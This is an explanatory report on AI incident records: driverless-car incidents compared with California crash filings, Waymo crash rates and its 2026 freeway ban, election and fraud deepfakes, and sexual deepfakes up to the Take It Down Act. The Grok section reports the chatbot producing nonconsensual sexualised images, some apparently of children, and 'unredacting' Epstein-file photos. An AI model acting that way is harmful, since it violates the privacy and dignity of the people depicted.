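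The state law that followed in 2024 dealt mainly with a less dramatic problem, cars that stalled in traffic and got in the way of fire and police crews. San Francisco officials had complained about this for more than a year. The law requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line and lets emergency officials move a stopped car or order cars out of an area.

Driverless cars became less prominent in AI news despite these events. In the OECD's study of 14 themes, they fell from about 18% of recorded AI news events in 2022 to under 8% in 2025, though the number of events may still have risen. Meanwhile, driverless cars drove more, which increased the opportunity for harm. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

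### The database against the collision filings

Abraham and colleagues examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AIID, dated July 2014 to February 2025 and covered by 565 reports. They compared the monthly counts with the collision reports that companies must file with the DMV within ten days.

| | AIID | California filings |
|---|---|---|
| Most events in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Months with no event | 54% | None |
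| Lasting shifts in the series | 3 | 5, of which 2 coincide with the AIID's |
| After Cruise stopped driving in October 2023 | Incidents rose slightly | Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to near zero |

The monthly counts from the database and the filings had a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.123. Pearson's r has the same scale as Spearman's ρ but compares the counts themselves instead of their ranks. Squaring r shows that the two series share about 1.5% of their variation. Because the database might lag behind the filings, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which is still low enough to be due to chance.

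They then sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", using the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Two unrelated series with the same mix of phases would match in 9.7% of months by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the records achieved:

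κ = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

This is close to the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incident in 46 months, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", while the filings contained at least one collision every month and so never put a month in that phase. In the other 39 months, the records agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

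It is also unclear which months the comparison covers. The paper reports 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The position it gives for the Cruise suspension in the DMV series fits a January 2019 start. An 85-month period starting then would end in January 2026, almost a year after the incident data end. If the researchers filled the extra months with zeros in the AIID series, the database would look emptier and the match could look worse than it was. The paper does not explain the difference.

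Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million reported miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time, above the 5% threshold researchers usually use. Over four years, the slope would add up to a drop of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. A large decline is therefore possible but not established. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless interpret the figures as a sign that the incidents are due to growth in driving rather than rising danger.

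The denominator, 23.4 million miles, is probably too small as well. California's old rules required annual mileage reports only for cars on testing permits, according to the California State Assembly, and Waymo's commercial service ran on a deployment permit. If the total leaves out that fast-growing service, a full count of miles would show a lower incident rate and probably a steeper fall. The numerator is too large, since it includes incidents in other states and incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision.

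### What a weak correlation means for other records

A database with so few events could not have matched the filings closely even if it had sampled them fairly. Suppose that each collision had the same chance p of entering the database, whatever the month. If the filings average m collisions a month with variance V, the expected correlation is:

r = √[pV / (pV + (1 − p)m)]

The filings average roughly ten collisions a month and the database about 0.8 incidents, so p is about 1/12. The paper does not give the variance, but a peak of 22 suggests about 25. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.43, so even an unbiased sample of this size would have followed the collisions only loosely. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower still, and sampling error would raise it to about 0.34 at most, so the small sample probably does not explain all of the mismatch.

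Another reason is that the two records cover different events. Atherton's list of AIID entries added between May and July 2026 includes nine robotaxi incidents. Judging by their titles, six involved no collision with another road user or vehicle. For example, one car obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. The filings, by contrast, include many trivial collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Until the federal rules changed, in June 2025 according to Waymo (2025), a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking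 lot counted as a crash.

Journalists have good reason to ignore such scrapes. A comparison with serious crashes alone would be a fairer test of the database, but Abraham and colleagues did not make one. The AIID would not help much in identifying those crashes. No incident is marked "severe" in the severity field they used, not even the Uber death, because the field was designed to record national-security impact.

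The result is a strong reason not to treat a monthly rise or fall in news-based incident counts for other harms as a change in the harm itself. After Cruise's cars came off the road, its collisions almost stopped, but coverage of the scandal continued and the database's count rose slightly. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reliable measure of harm would have fallen.

A robotaxi crash is far easier to record than a biased loan decision, so the correlation can't be used to estimate how much of any other harm the databases miss. The broad ranking of categories could also still be right despite a poor monthly match within one category.

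The articles behind the counts may be more useful than the counts. Abraham and colleagues read the AIID reports for signs of where companies were operating and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They argue that a panel of experts could use such reports to judge risk where no official record exists. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen the DMV data, so this was not a blind test. The turning points also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safely they drove.

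### Crash rates

Crash rates per mile are much more informative than either set of counts. The two main analyses compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Type of crash | Likely to be reported to police | Any reported injury |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
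| Human crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The rates per million miles in the IIHS column come from Smart Cities Dive. Counting only injury crashes, IIHS found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, which works out to about three crashes instead of the 58 that human drivers would have had.

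Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, and the two analyses handle this differently. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, rather than 82%. IIHS instead removed minor Waymo crashes in its study, *Rise of the machines*, by judging from the company's descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That step is subjective, but about half of all human crashes go unreported, and counting only the reported ones makes human drivers look better than they are.

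The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than with human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because both use crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it disclosed voluntarily. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, and other operators don't publish theirs. IIHS therefore couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other operator, so the good safety record applies only to Waymo.

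### The 2026 freeway restriction

Waymo faced regulatory action despite its good crash record. The AIID lists an April 2026 incident in which Waymo robotaxis entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. In May, passengers' videos of such incidents spread online, and Waymo suspended freeway service. It updated its software in a six-week recall and prepared to return to freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

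The update did not solve the problem. The next incident was on 5 November, when three cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The agency found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and required evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it would lift the order, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It still stopped using freeways elsewhere, after operating on them in five of its 13 areas,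 according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). On 21 November, Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026) reported another recall.

In its freeway order, the DMV cited repeated entries, after an earlier fix, into places where people work on foot. That makes the order a poor example of the "overreactions caused by a single viral video" that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, had warned against in response to the IIHS study. Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses benchmarks for surface streets and excludes freeways, so it is of little use in assessing this fault. Crash filings would not reveal it either, because there was no crash. The news-based record therefore included a real danger that the official one was not designed to capture. Similarly, the DMV knew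 about cars that stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports until new rules in April 2026 required companies to report them.

The DMV could act six days after the Highway 101 incident because it knew whom to order off the road and had the power to do it. Only six companies have received a California permit to test without a driver, and only three a permit to deploy driverless cars. The DMV can withdraw these permits. Required reports can also alert it to a problem before the public takes an interest. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV revoked the company's permit soon after receiving a report of the crash. This oversight depends on honest reporting, which is why the claims about Cruise's video mattered so much.

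Until 2026 the agency could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it had done so to just two companies. The April rules added narrower penalties, including limits on fleet size, hours and types of road. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the November order applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for deployment, but that its cars could keep carrying passengers on city streets. Abraham and colleagues contrast this control with deepfake software, which anonymous users copy freely and no agency can recall.

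## Deepfakes in elections and in fraud

The same software can fake a video of a candidate admitting a crime or a finance minister recommending an investment. The most prominent warnings before 2024 were about elections, and by the end of 2025 more than half of US states had laws on political deepfakes. Researchers have found little evidence that deepfakes changed the result of a major election. Legislators had less to do about fraud because it was already a crime. But fraud victims can show what they lost, and scams are the largest group of recent entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

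### Warnings and the Biden robocall

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years in its annual survey of experts. It added that AI was amplifying false information that could destabilise societies. The ranking covered false information of every kind, not only deepfakes. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported a more specific warning from experts that generative AI could flood American voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of electoral fraud.

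Similar fears had arisen and faded before. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists several. A 1912 American bill, which failed in the Senate, would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. In 2019 OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 language models, partly because they might generate misinformation. Commentators expected political deepfakes to spread widely before the 2020 US election, and in 2023 news outlets reported fears of a flood of misinformation when Meta released its LLaMA model.

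The warnings seemed to come true in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reports that a New Orleans street magician hired by a political consultant made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

The authorities responded quickly, mostly with rules they already had. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-generated ones, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. State prosecutors also brought 13 felony charges, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. Nobody has shown that the call kept voters at home. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, for it to work, people had to believe the president was personally calling to ask them not to vote.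 A human impersonator could have made the same recording.

### State laws and the courts

Texas and California had election-deepfake laws in force by January 2020, well before the current generation of AI tools. By December 2025, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Some states ban political deepfakes close to an election, and others require a label. These laws are only part of the deepfake legislation MultiState counted in 2025, because many deepfake laws concern nonconsensual sexual images.

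The 2026 campaign showed the limits of both time-limited bans and disclosure rules. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact reports that the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated advertisements mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, almost six months before the vote. A bill to require labels year-round passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Oregon requires disclosure. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reports that officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress who had already lost his primary, had broken the two-year-old law with a series of online videos.

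Courts have struck down some of the broader laws. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive election content after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. In August 2025 the same judge struck that law down on First Amendment free speech grounds. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A law broad enough to cover most of the campaign may therefore not survive a lawsuit. The United States has no federal regulation of AI in politics (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

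### The 78 election deepfakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan checked the warnings against the WIRED AI Elections Project, a list of known uses of AI to make political content in elections worldwide in 2024. They judged whether the maker meant to deceive in each of the 78 cases. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. The most common purpose, in 19 of them, was to improve campaign material. A candidate in California with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

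Hiring actors, impersonators or video editors to make each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. But that is still hundreds of times the price of the Biden recording, and the difference would matter to anyone who wanted thousands of fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that production was never the main obstacle, because a propagandist still has to reach an audience. People mostly accept false stories that suit what they already believe, and the fakes do not have to be high-quality to persuade them.

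The prevalence of "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, supports this reply. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes used seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was above 20 to one. If cost had been holding propagandists back, AI should have had a larger share by then.

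The review can only cover fakes that somebody noticed, and the most convincing ones are the most likely to go unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may be missing many entries. A separate German Marshall Fund list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries. That does not suggest a vastly larger problem, but this list would also miss fakes that nobody noticed.

Other evidence from 2024 also suggests that AI played a small part in election misinformation. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, but no evidence that they changed the results. The security researcher Bruce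 Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive either of two major false stories from the final weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation from Kapoor and Narayanan's for why deceptive deepfakes were rare. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to limit legal and reputational risks. If fear of legal trouble kept the number down, the low count is partly due to the laws and doesn't prove that they were unnecessary. None of this work compares similar campaigns in states with and without such laws, which would help separate the two explanations.

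### The 2026 midterms

AI became a routine campaign tool in the November 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified at least $19.7 million of spending on AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by late May. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at just under $80 million across at least 164 advertisements by early September. Amos's *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (2026) reports that it had passed $137 million by mid-October.

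These figures are still small compared with all political advertising. The May total was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent. The September total was under 3% of the almost $3 billion that the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) counted through 9 August, and the share would be lower if that count also ran to September.

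Part of the growth may come from the researchers broadening their search. In May they followed news stories about AI advertisements, looked for AI disclaimers and watched for deepfakes. By September they were also looking for other AI visuals. They warn that they are undercounting. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, add that many of the advertisements carry no disclosure because state laws differ so much. An advertisement is therefore easier to find if it ran in a state that requires a label or if journalists wrote about it.

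Republican groups were behind about 80% of the messages. Amos describes many of the advertisements as humorous or exaggerated, such as one that showed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman, and most of the money did not go to secret forgeries. Some advertisements were more realistic, such as the deepfakes of opponents used by the Senate Republicans' campaign committee.

Javaid (2026) reported after the vote, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the advertisements had failed to move voters. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race in Texas. Republicans lost heavily across the country despite paying for most of the AI advertising. These results rule out a decisive advantage for the side that uses the most AI, but they don't show that the advertisements had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without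 the deepfakes, and a bad year for the president's party would have hidden a small gain from the advertising. A proper test would compare similar voters who did and did not see an advertisement.

Meta's 2024 figure of less than 1% came from fact-checkers' ratings. Meta and X label some AI content but have since replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users (The Express Tribune, 2026). Meta can therefore no longer produce a comparable figure for American elections, including the midterms.

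### Trust and smaller countries

A deepfake can do harm without changing an election result. It may make voters less willing to believe anything they see, or reinforce a false impression of a candidate. Kaylyn Schiff and her colleague, also named Schiff, study political deepfakes and are interested in the second effect. One of them told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring partisan hostility in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that deepfakes create a "liar's dividend", which lets powerful people dismiss real but embarrassing footage as AI-generated. This harm won't appear in a database of deepfakes, because the footage is real.

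Some records simply assert damage to trust. In March 2026 the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) listed the Senate Republicans' advertisements as an incident and stated that they were "eroding voter trust and undermining democratic processes". A language model wrote that summary from news reports. The claim may be true, but establishing it would require repeated surveys and a way to separate the effect of deepfakes from everything else that makes Americans distrust politics.

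Evidence is even scarcer outside large Western countries. Ingram, in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, describes a case from Bangladesh. In September 2023, a pro-government site posted a video of a fictitious news presenter accusing American diplomats of interfering in the coming election. The site had reportedly used a commercial video generator that costs as little as $24 a month. The governing party won overwhelmingly, but the video's effect is unclear.

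Such cases can enter the AIID years after they happen. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its editors added an incident from February 2020, when India's governing party used deepfake videos of one of its politicians to reach voters in Delhi who spoke another language. In the next three months, Atherton searched Balkan and other southeastern European news sources for missed cases. One of the new entries describes a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles, with AI-generated faces, that promoted a Bulgarian party's posts before an election. The case involved no single viral video, so a search for famous deepfakes would have missed it. The finding of "little evidence of harm" is therefore much stronger for the United States and Britain, where many people were looking, than for Bulgaria or Bangladesh.

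### Deepfake fraud

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's snapshot, 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents (77%) fall in the category that includes fraud, but that category also covers sexual imagery and other harms, so it is too broad to measure fraud. Atherton sorted the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 into narrower groups. Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest group, with 22 incidents (20%). Political misinformation and influence operations, which include fake war footage as well as election material, were second with 16.

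One of the largest cases dates from October 2025. According to its title in the AIID, scammers used deepfake investment advertisements to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor (roughly $50 million), an average of about 100,000 kronor each. Atherton groups the case with many others that follow the same pattern. A video that appears to show a politician, newsreader or business leader endorsing an investment reaches a large audience on social networks, and scammers lead the people who respond through steps that end with a transfer of money. The video has to seem plausible only until the victim acts, and the scammers can adjust it according to what draws clicks and messages.

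The Swedish case counts as one incident, as does a January 2026 case in which a caller used a cloned voice to take about $1,080 from the owner of a play school in Indore, India. The Swedish losses were tens of thousands of times larger. A count of incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many people lose money or how much they lose.

Kapoor and Narayanan left scams out of their argument about elections because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. An election deepfake has to change many votes to matter, and much of its audience has already chosen a side, but a scammer can profit if one viewer in ten thousand pays. Political supporters may share a crude fake because they like its message. A parent who hears a daughter's voice on the phone is responding to the voice itself, which an ordinary video editor could not have imitated cheaply before AI.

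### How much money people lose

Complaint statistics provide a check that does not depend on journalists. For 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses, and the Federal Trade Commission received reports of $12.5 billion in fraud losses. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Both cover every method of deception, including fake invoices and romance scams run entirely by text message, so neither is an estimate of AI fraud.

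AI fraud cases are hard to separate from other fraud, even when a complaint form includes a question about AI. Victims can report a cloned voice only if they realise it was cloned, and many never find out what software a scammer used. Others may blame AI for a call that a human impersonator made. Complaint forms also can't measure how much extra harm AI causes, because some of the money lost in AI scams would have been lost to older methods anyway.

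Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with surveys of who receives scam calls to estimate how many people encounter voice-clone fraud. Repeating the surveys would show whether those encounters are becoming more common, and adding questions about losses would show whether each encounter is becoming more dangerous. For now, deepfake fraud clearly causes large losses in individual cases, but its share of all fraud is much less certain.

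### Why fraud needed fewer new laws

Deepfake fraud is illegal under the same laws as other fraud. The US federal wire fraud statute, for example, covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications, whatever tool the fraudster uses. Consumer protection law prohibits false endorsements, and the FCC's 2024 ruling applies to fraudulent robocalls as well as political ones. A legislature can add a specific offence or a longer sentence to these existing laws.

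Lying about a candidate, unlike fraud, is often legal in the United States, so a state that wants to stop election deepfakes needs a new prohibition, which then has to survive a First Amendment challenge. This difference in existing law is a good explanation for why legislators have written more new rules for election deepfakes than for deepfake fraud, though counts of laws can't prove it. Politicians may also have felt the electoral threat more keenly because election deepfakes imitate them.

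Fraud is already illegal, but fraud laws do little against scammers who are anonymous or abroad. The law can more easily reach the platforms that carry their advertisements and the banks that move the money. Kapoor and Narayanan note that large platforms have long removed networks of scammers, though some arguably spend too little on it. An AIID entry from November 2025 covers reports that Meta's automated advertising systems had enabled fraud on a large scale. New legislation could do more by giving such companies duties than by adding another ban on fraud, but few of the state AI laws passed in 2025 put duties on private companies.

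### Has deepfake harm risen?

Abraham and colleagues, who compared driverless-car incidents with crash filings, also looked for a trend in deepfakes, using 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The set combines fraudulent, political and other deepfakes, and there is no official record to check it against.

They first adjusted recent months upwards to allow for late reports. A statistical model then predicted each month's incidents from the availability of deepfake tools, Google searches for the word "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. The signal they studied was the part that the model did not predict:

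excess = log(recorded incidents) − log(predicted incidents)

An algorithm that detects lasting shifts found that this signal shifted upward in March 2022. The signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the next 43 months. Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfake harm had risen to a higher level and stayed there, without the recoveries that followed driverless-car crises.

The date of the break is uncertain. The main analysis puts it in March 2022, but reruns with different assumptions about how fast old tools become obsolete put it in September 2021 or February 2022. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its own list of tools credits Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023. With a more sensitive setting, the algorithm divides the period into five parts, and the part with the highest signal begins in January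 2023.

| Period | Incidents per month | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

The signal was raised on average over the 43 months, but it was not high throughout. In the last eight months, recorded incidents reached their highest level while the excess fell back almost to the mean. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or their measure of exposure had grown faster than the incidents.

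That measure is the weakest part of the analysis. It counts the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, gave to eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. A star works like a bookmark, so it does not show that anyone ran the software or used it to deceive anyone. Scammers can also use commercial services that have no stars, like the video generator in the Bangladeshi case. The number of tools is also a poor measure of how many people see a fake advertisement or answer a fake call, which is the exposure that matters to victims.

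The index runs from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can grow no more than tenfold, whereas incidents per month grew 66-fold between the first and last periods in the table. The model's time trend absorbs much of the remaining growth. A positive excess therefore means that incidents were above a curve fitted to those same incidents. It does not show that deepfake tools caused more harm per use.

The study's findings about policy are even less reliable. It attributes a large fall in risk to a TikTok policy change in August 2020, based on a comparison of the three months before the change with the three months after. At the rate of incidents then, a three-month window would contain about one incident or none. The same test found no significant effect from the Texas and California election laws, but with so few incidents it could hardly have detected one.

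Recorded incidents rose from about one every five months to 13 a month, an increase too large to be a statistical accident. Some of it surely reflects cheaper and better tools. But Abraham and colleagues accept that no adjustment can fully separate the growth of deepfake harm from the growing number of people looking for it.

### How a blog post became a "study"

On 2 February 2026, Atherton published one of the AIID's regular blog posts about new entries. It described 108 additions under headings that included "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

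The post, an editor's informal description of a batch of records, called impersonation for profit the largest theme. It did not estimate how common such fraud was, how much money people had lost or whether the rate was rising. About a quarter of the 108 entries were scams, judging by their titles. Atherton's own count for the following batch was 20%. Both shares depend on what contributors submitted and where the editor searched, so they are weak evidence of how common scams are.

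Abraham and colleagues take the episode as a sign that the public wants clear statements about AI risks and that making them carries responsibility. The episode also shows how the same evidence can be counted twice. Journalists reported individual scams, the AIID collected their reports, an editor described the collection, and a newspaper then presented the description as research. Someone who consulted both the database and the newspaper might think two independent sources agreed, although both relied on the same news reports.

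## Sexual deepfakes

In 2019, when most warnings about deepfakes concerned elections and cyberattacks, nearly all the deepfake videos researchers found online were pornographic. A few American states passed laws that year, but Congress did not act until 2025, and the European Union's ban on AI tools for making such images began to apply only in December 2026.

### The 2019 count

The most often quoted figure about deepfakes, that 96% are pornographic, comes from *The State of Deepfakes* by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019). Working for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, they counted 14,678 deepfake videos, almost twice the 7,964 that the company had found seven months earlier. Of the 14,678, sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 and mainstream pornography sites held 802, or 95.8% in total. The four largest deepfake pornography sites with available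 data had drawn more than 134 million views.

The count covers videos that their makers or hosts labelled as deepfakes. The team found the dedicated sites through Google searches and links from deepfake forums, and searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube, the same search mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only videos from channels that specialised in making them. The count would have missed a political deepfake that someone passed off as real on Facebook or WhatsApp. Two of the pornography sites may also have hosted some videos made without AI.

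These gaps probably inflate the 96%, but for pornography to make up only half of the total, the team would have to have missed more than 13,400 non-pornographic videos, over 21 times the 622 it found. Pornography therefore seems to have dominated the deepfake videos on the open, English-speaking web in mid-2019. The count doesn't cover still images or anything people shared privately.

Everyone the team identified on five of the largest pornographic sites was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The second figure is less reliable because the researchers found professions by looking up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database of mostly well-known people. A video of somebody's former girlfriend would rarely have a match there.

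Ajder and colleagues noted that much of the media attention went to politics and cybersecurity instead. Their two leading political examples were videos from Gabon and Malaysia. In each case, a politician's opponents or supporters called the video a deepfake, but experts found no sign of manipulation.

Press coverage could also spread the harm. DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, went on sale on 23 June 2019. Four days later the news site Motherboard published a critical article, and so many people tried to download the app that its servers failed within a day. The makers withdrew it, but others repackaged the software, and two new services offered what they called improved versions, starting at $1 a photograph.

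### The first state laws

States began to legislate on both sexual and election deepfakes in 2019. That October, Tech Brew (2019) reported that California had given people the right to sue anyone who made a pornographic deepfake of them without consent, and had separately outlawed deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. Virginia had already extended its criminal ban on nonconsensual pornography to deepfakes, and Texas had passed a law on election deepfakes.

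Both kinds of law then spread slowly until 2024. By January 2024 about ten states had a law on sexual deepfakes and five had one on political deepfakes. By the end of 2025 more than 40 states had a law covering sexual deepfakes of adults, children or both, compared with 26 for political ones. These totals are only roughly comparable, because a state can often cover sexual deepfakes by adding a few words to an existing crime, while an election law usually has to be written from scratch. MultiState's count of 67 deepfake laws in 2025 does not separate sexual from political deepfakes.

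### Schools, Taylor Swift, South Korea and Grok

The case that led to the US Take It Down Act began in October 2023, when classmates of two high school students took public photographs from the students' social media profiles and used "nudify" tools to make explicit images of them. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the law from there to a hearing the following June, where the students' families called for federal action.

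In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it, and the company briefly blocked searches for her name. Within a week, senators introduced a bill to let victims sue. Famous women had been the main subjects of deepfake pornography since 2017, so this case differed from earlier ones mainly in how many people saw the images.

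South Korea had even longer warning of the problem. South Koreans, mostly K-pop singers, made up a quarter of the people in the deepfake pornography that Deeptrace sampled. It became a national crisis in August 2024, when the public learned that people were trading sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and relatives in Telegram chat rooms. A month later, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

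The largest episode involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in other users' photographs, and it posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, and the group did not establish who had consented, so it does not measure the number of victims.

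Grok's images were also unusually easy for journalists and regulators to find. They appeared in public under the name of a large company that regulators could question, while most nudification happens on obscure websites and the results circulate in private. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also includes later cases involving Grok. According to Atherton's summer list, users asked Grok on 30 January 2026 to "unredact" photographs of children and women in the Epstein files, and it reportedly generated images.

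### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and the president signed it on 19 May. The act has two parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The first, which took effect immediately, makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries". The second requires platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks, and gave them a year to prepare.

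A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. According to the National Law Review, the duty covers any public website or app that mainly hosts users' content or regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images. A victim whose request fails can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which opened a complaints website when it began enforcing these rules in May 2026 (FTC, 2026).

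The agency also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. According to an FTC announcement, the companies appeared to break the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But the Act regulates what people publish and what platforms leave up, so a nudify company with a working removal form could satisfy the platform rules and keep selling its product.

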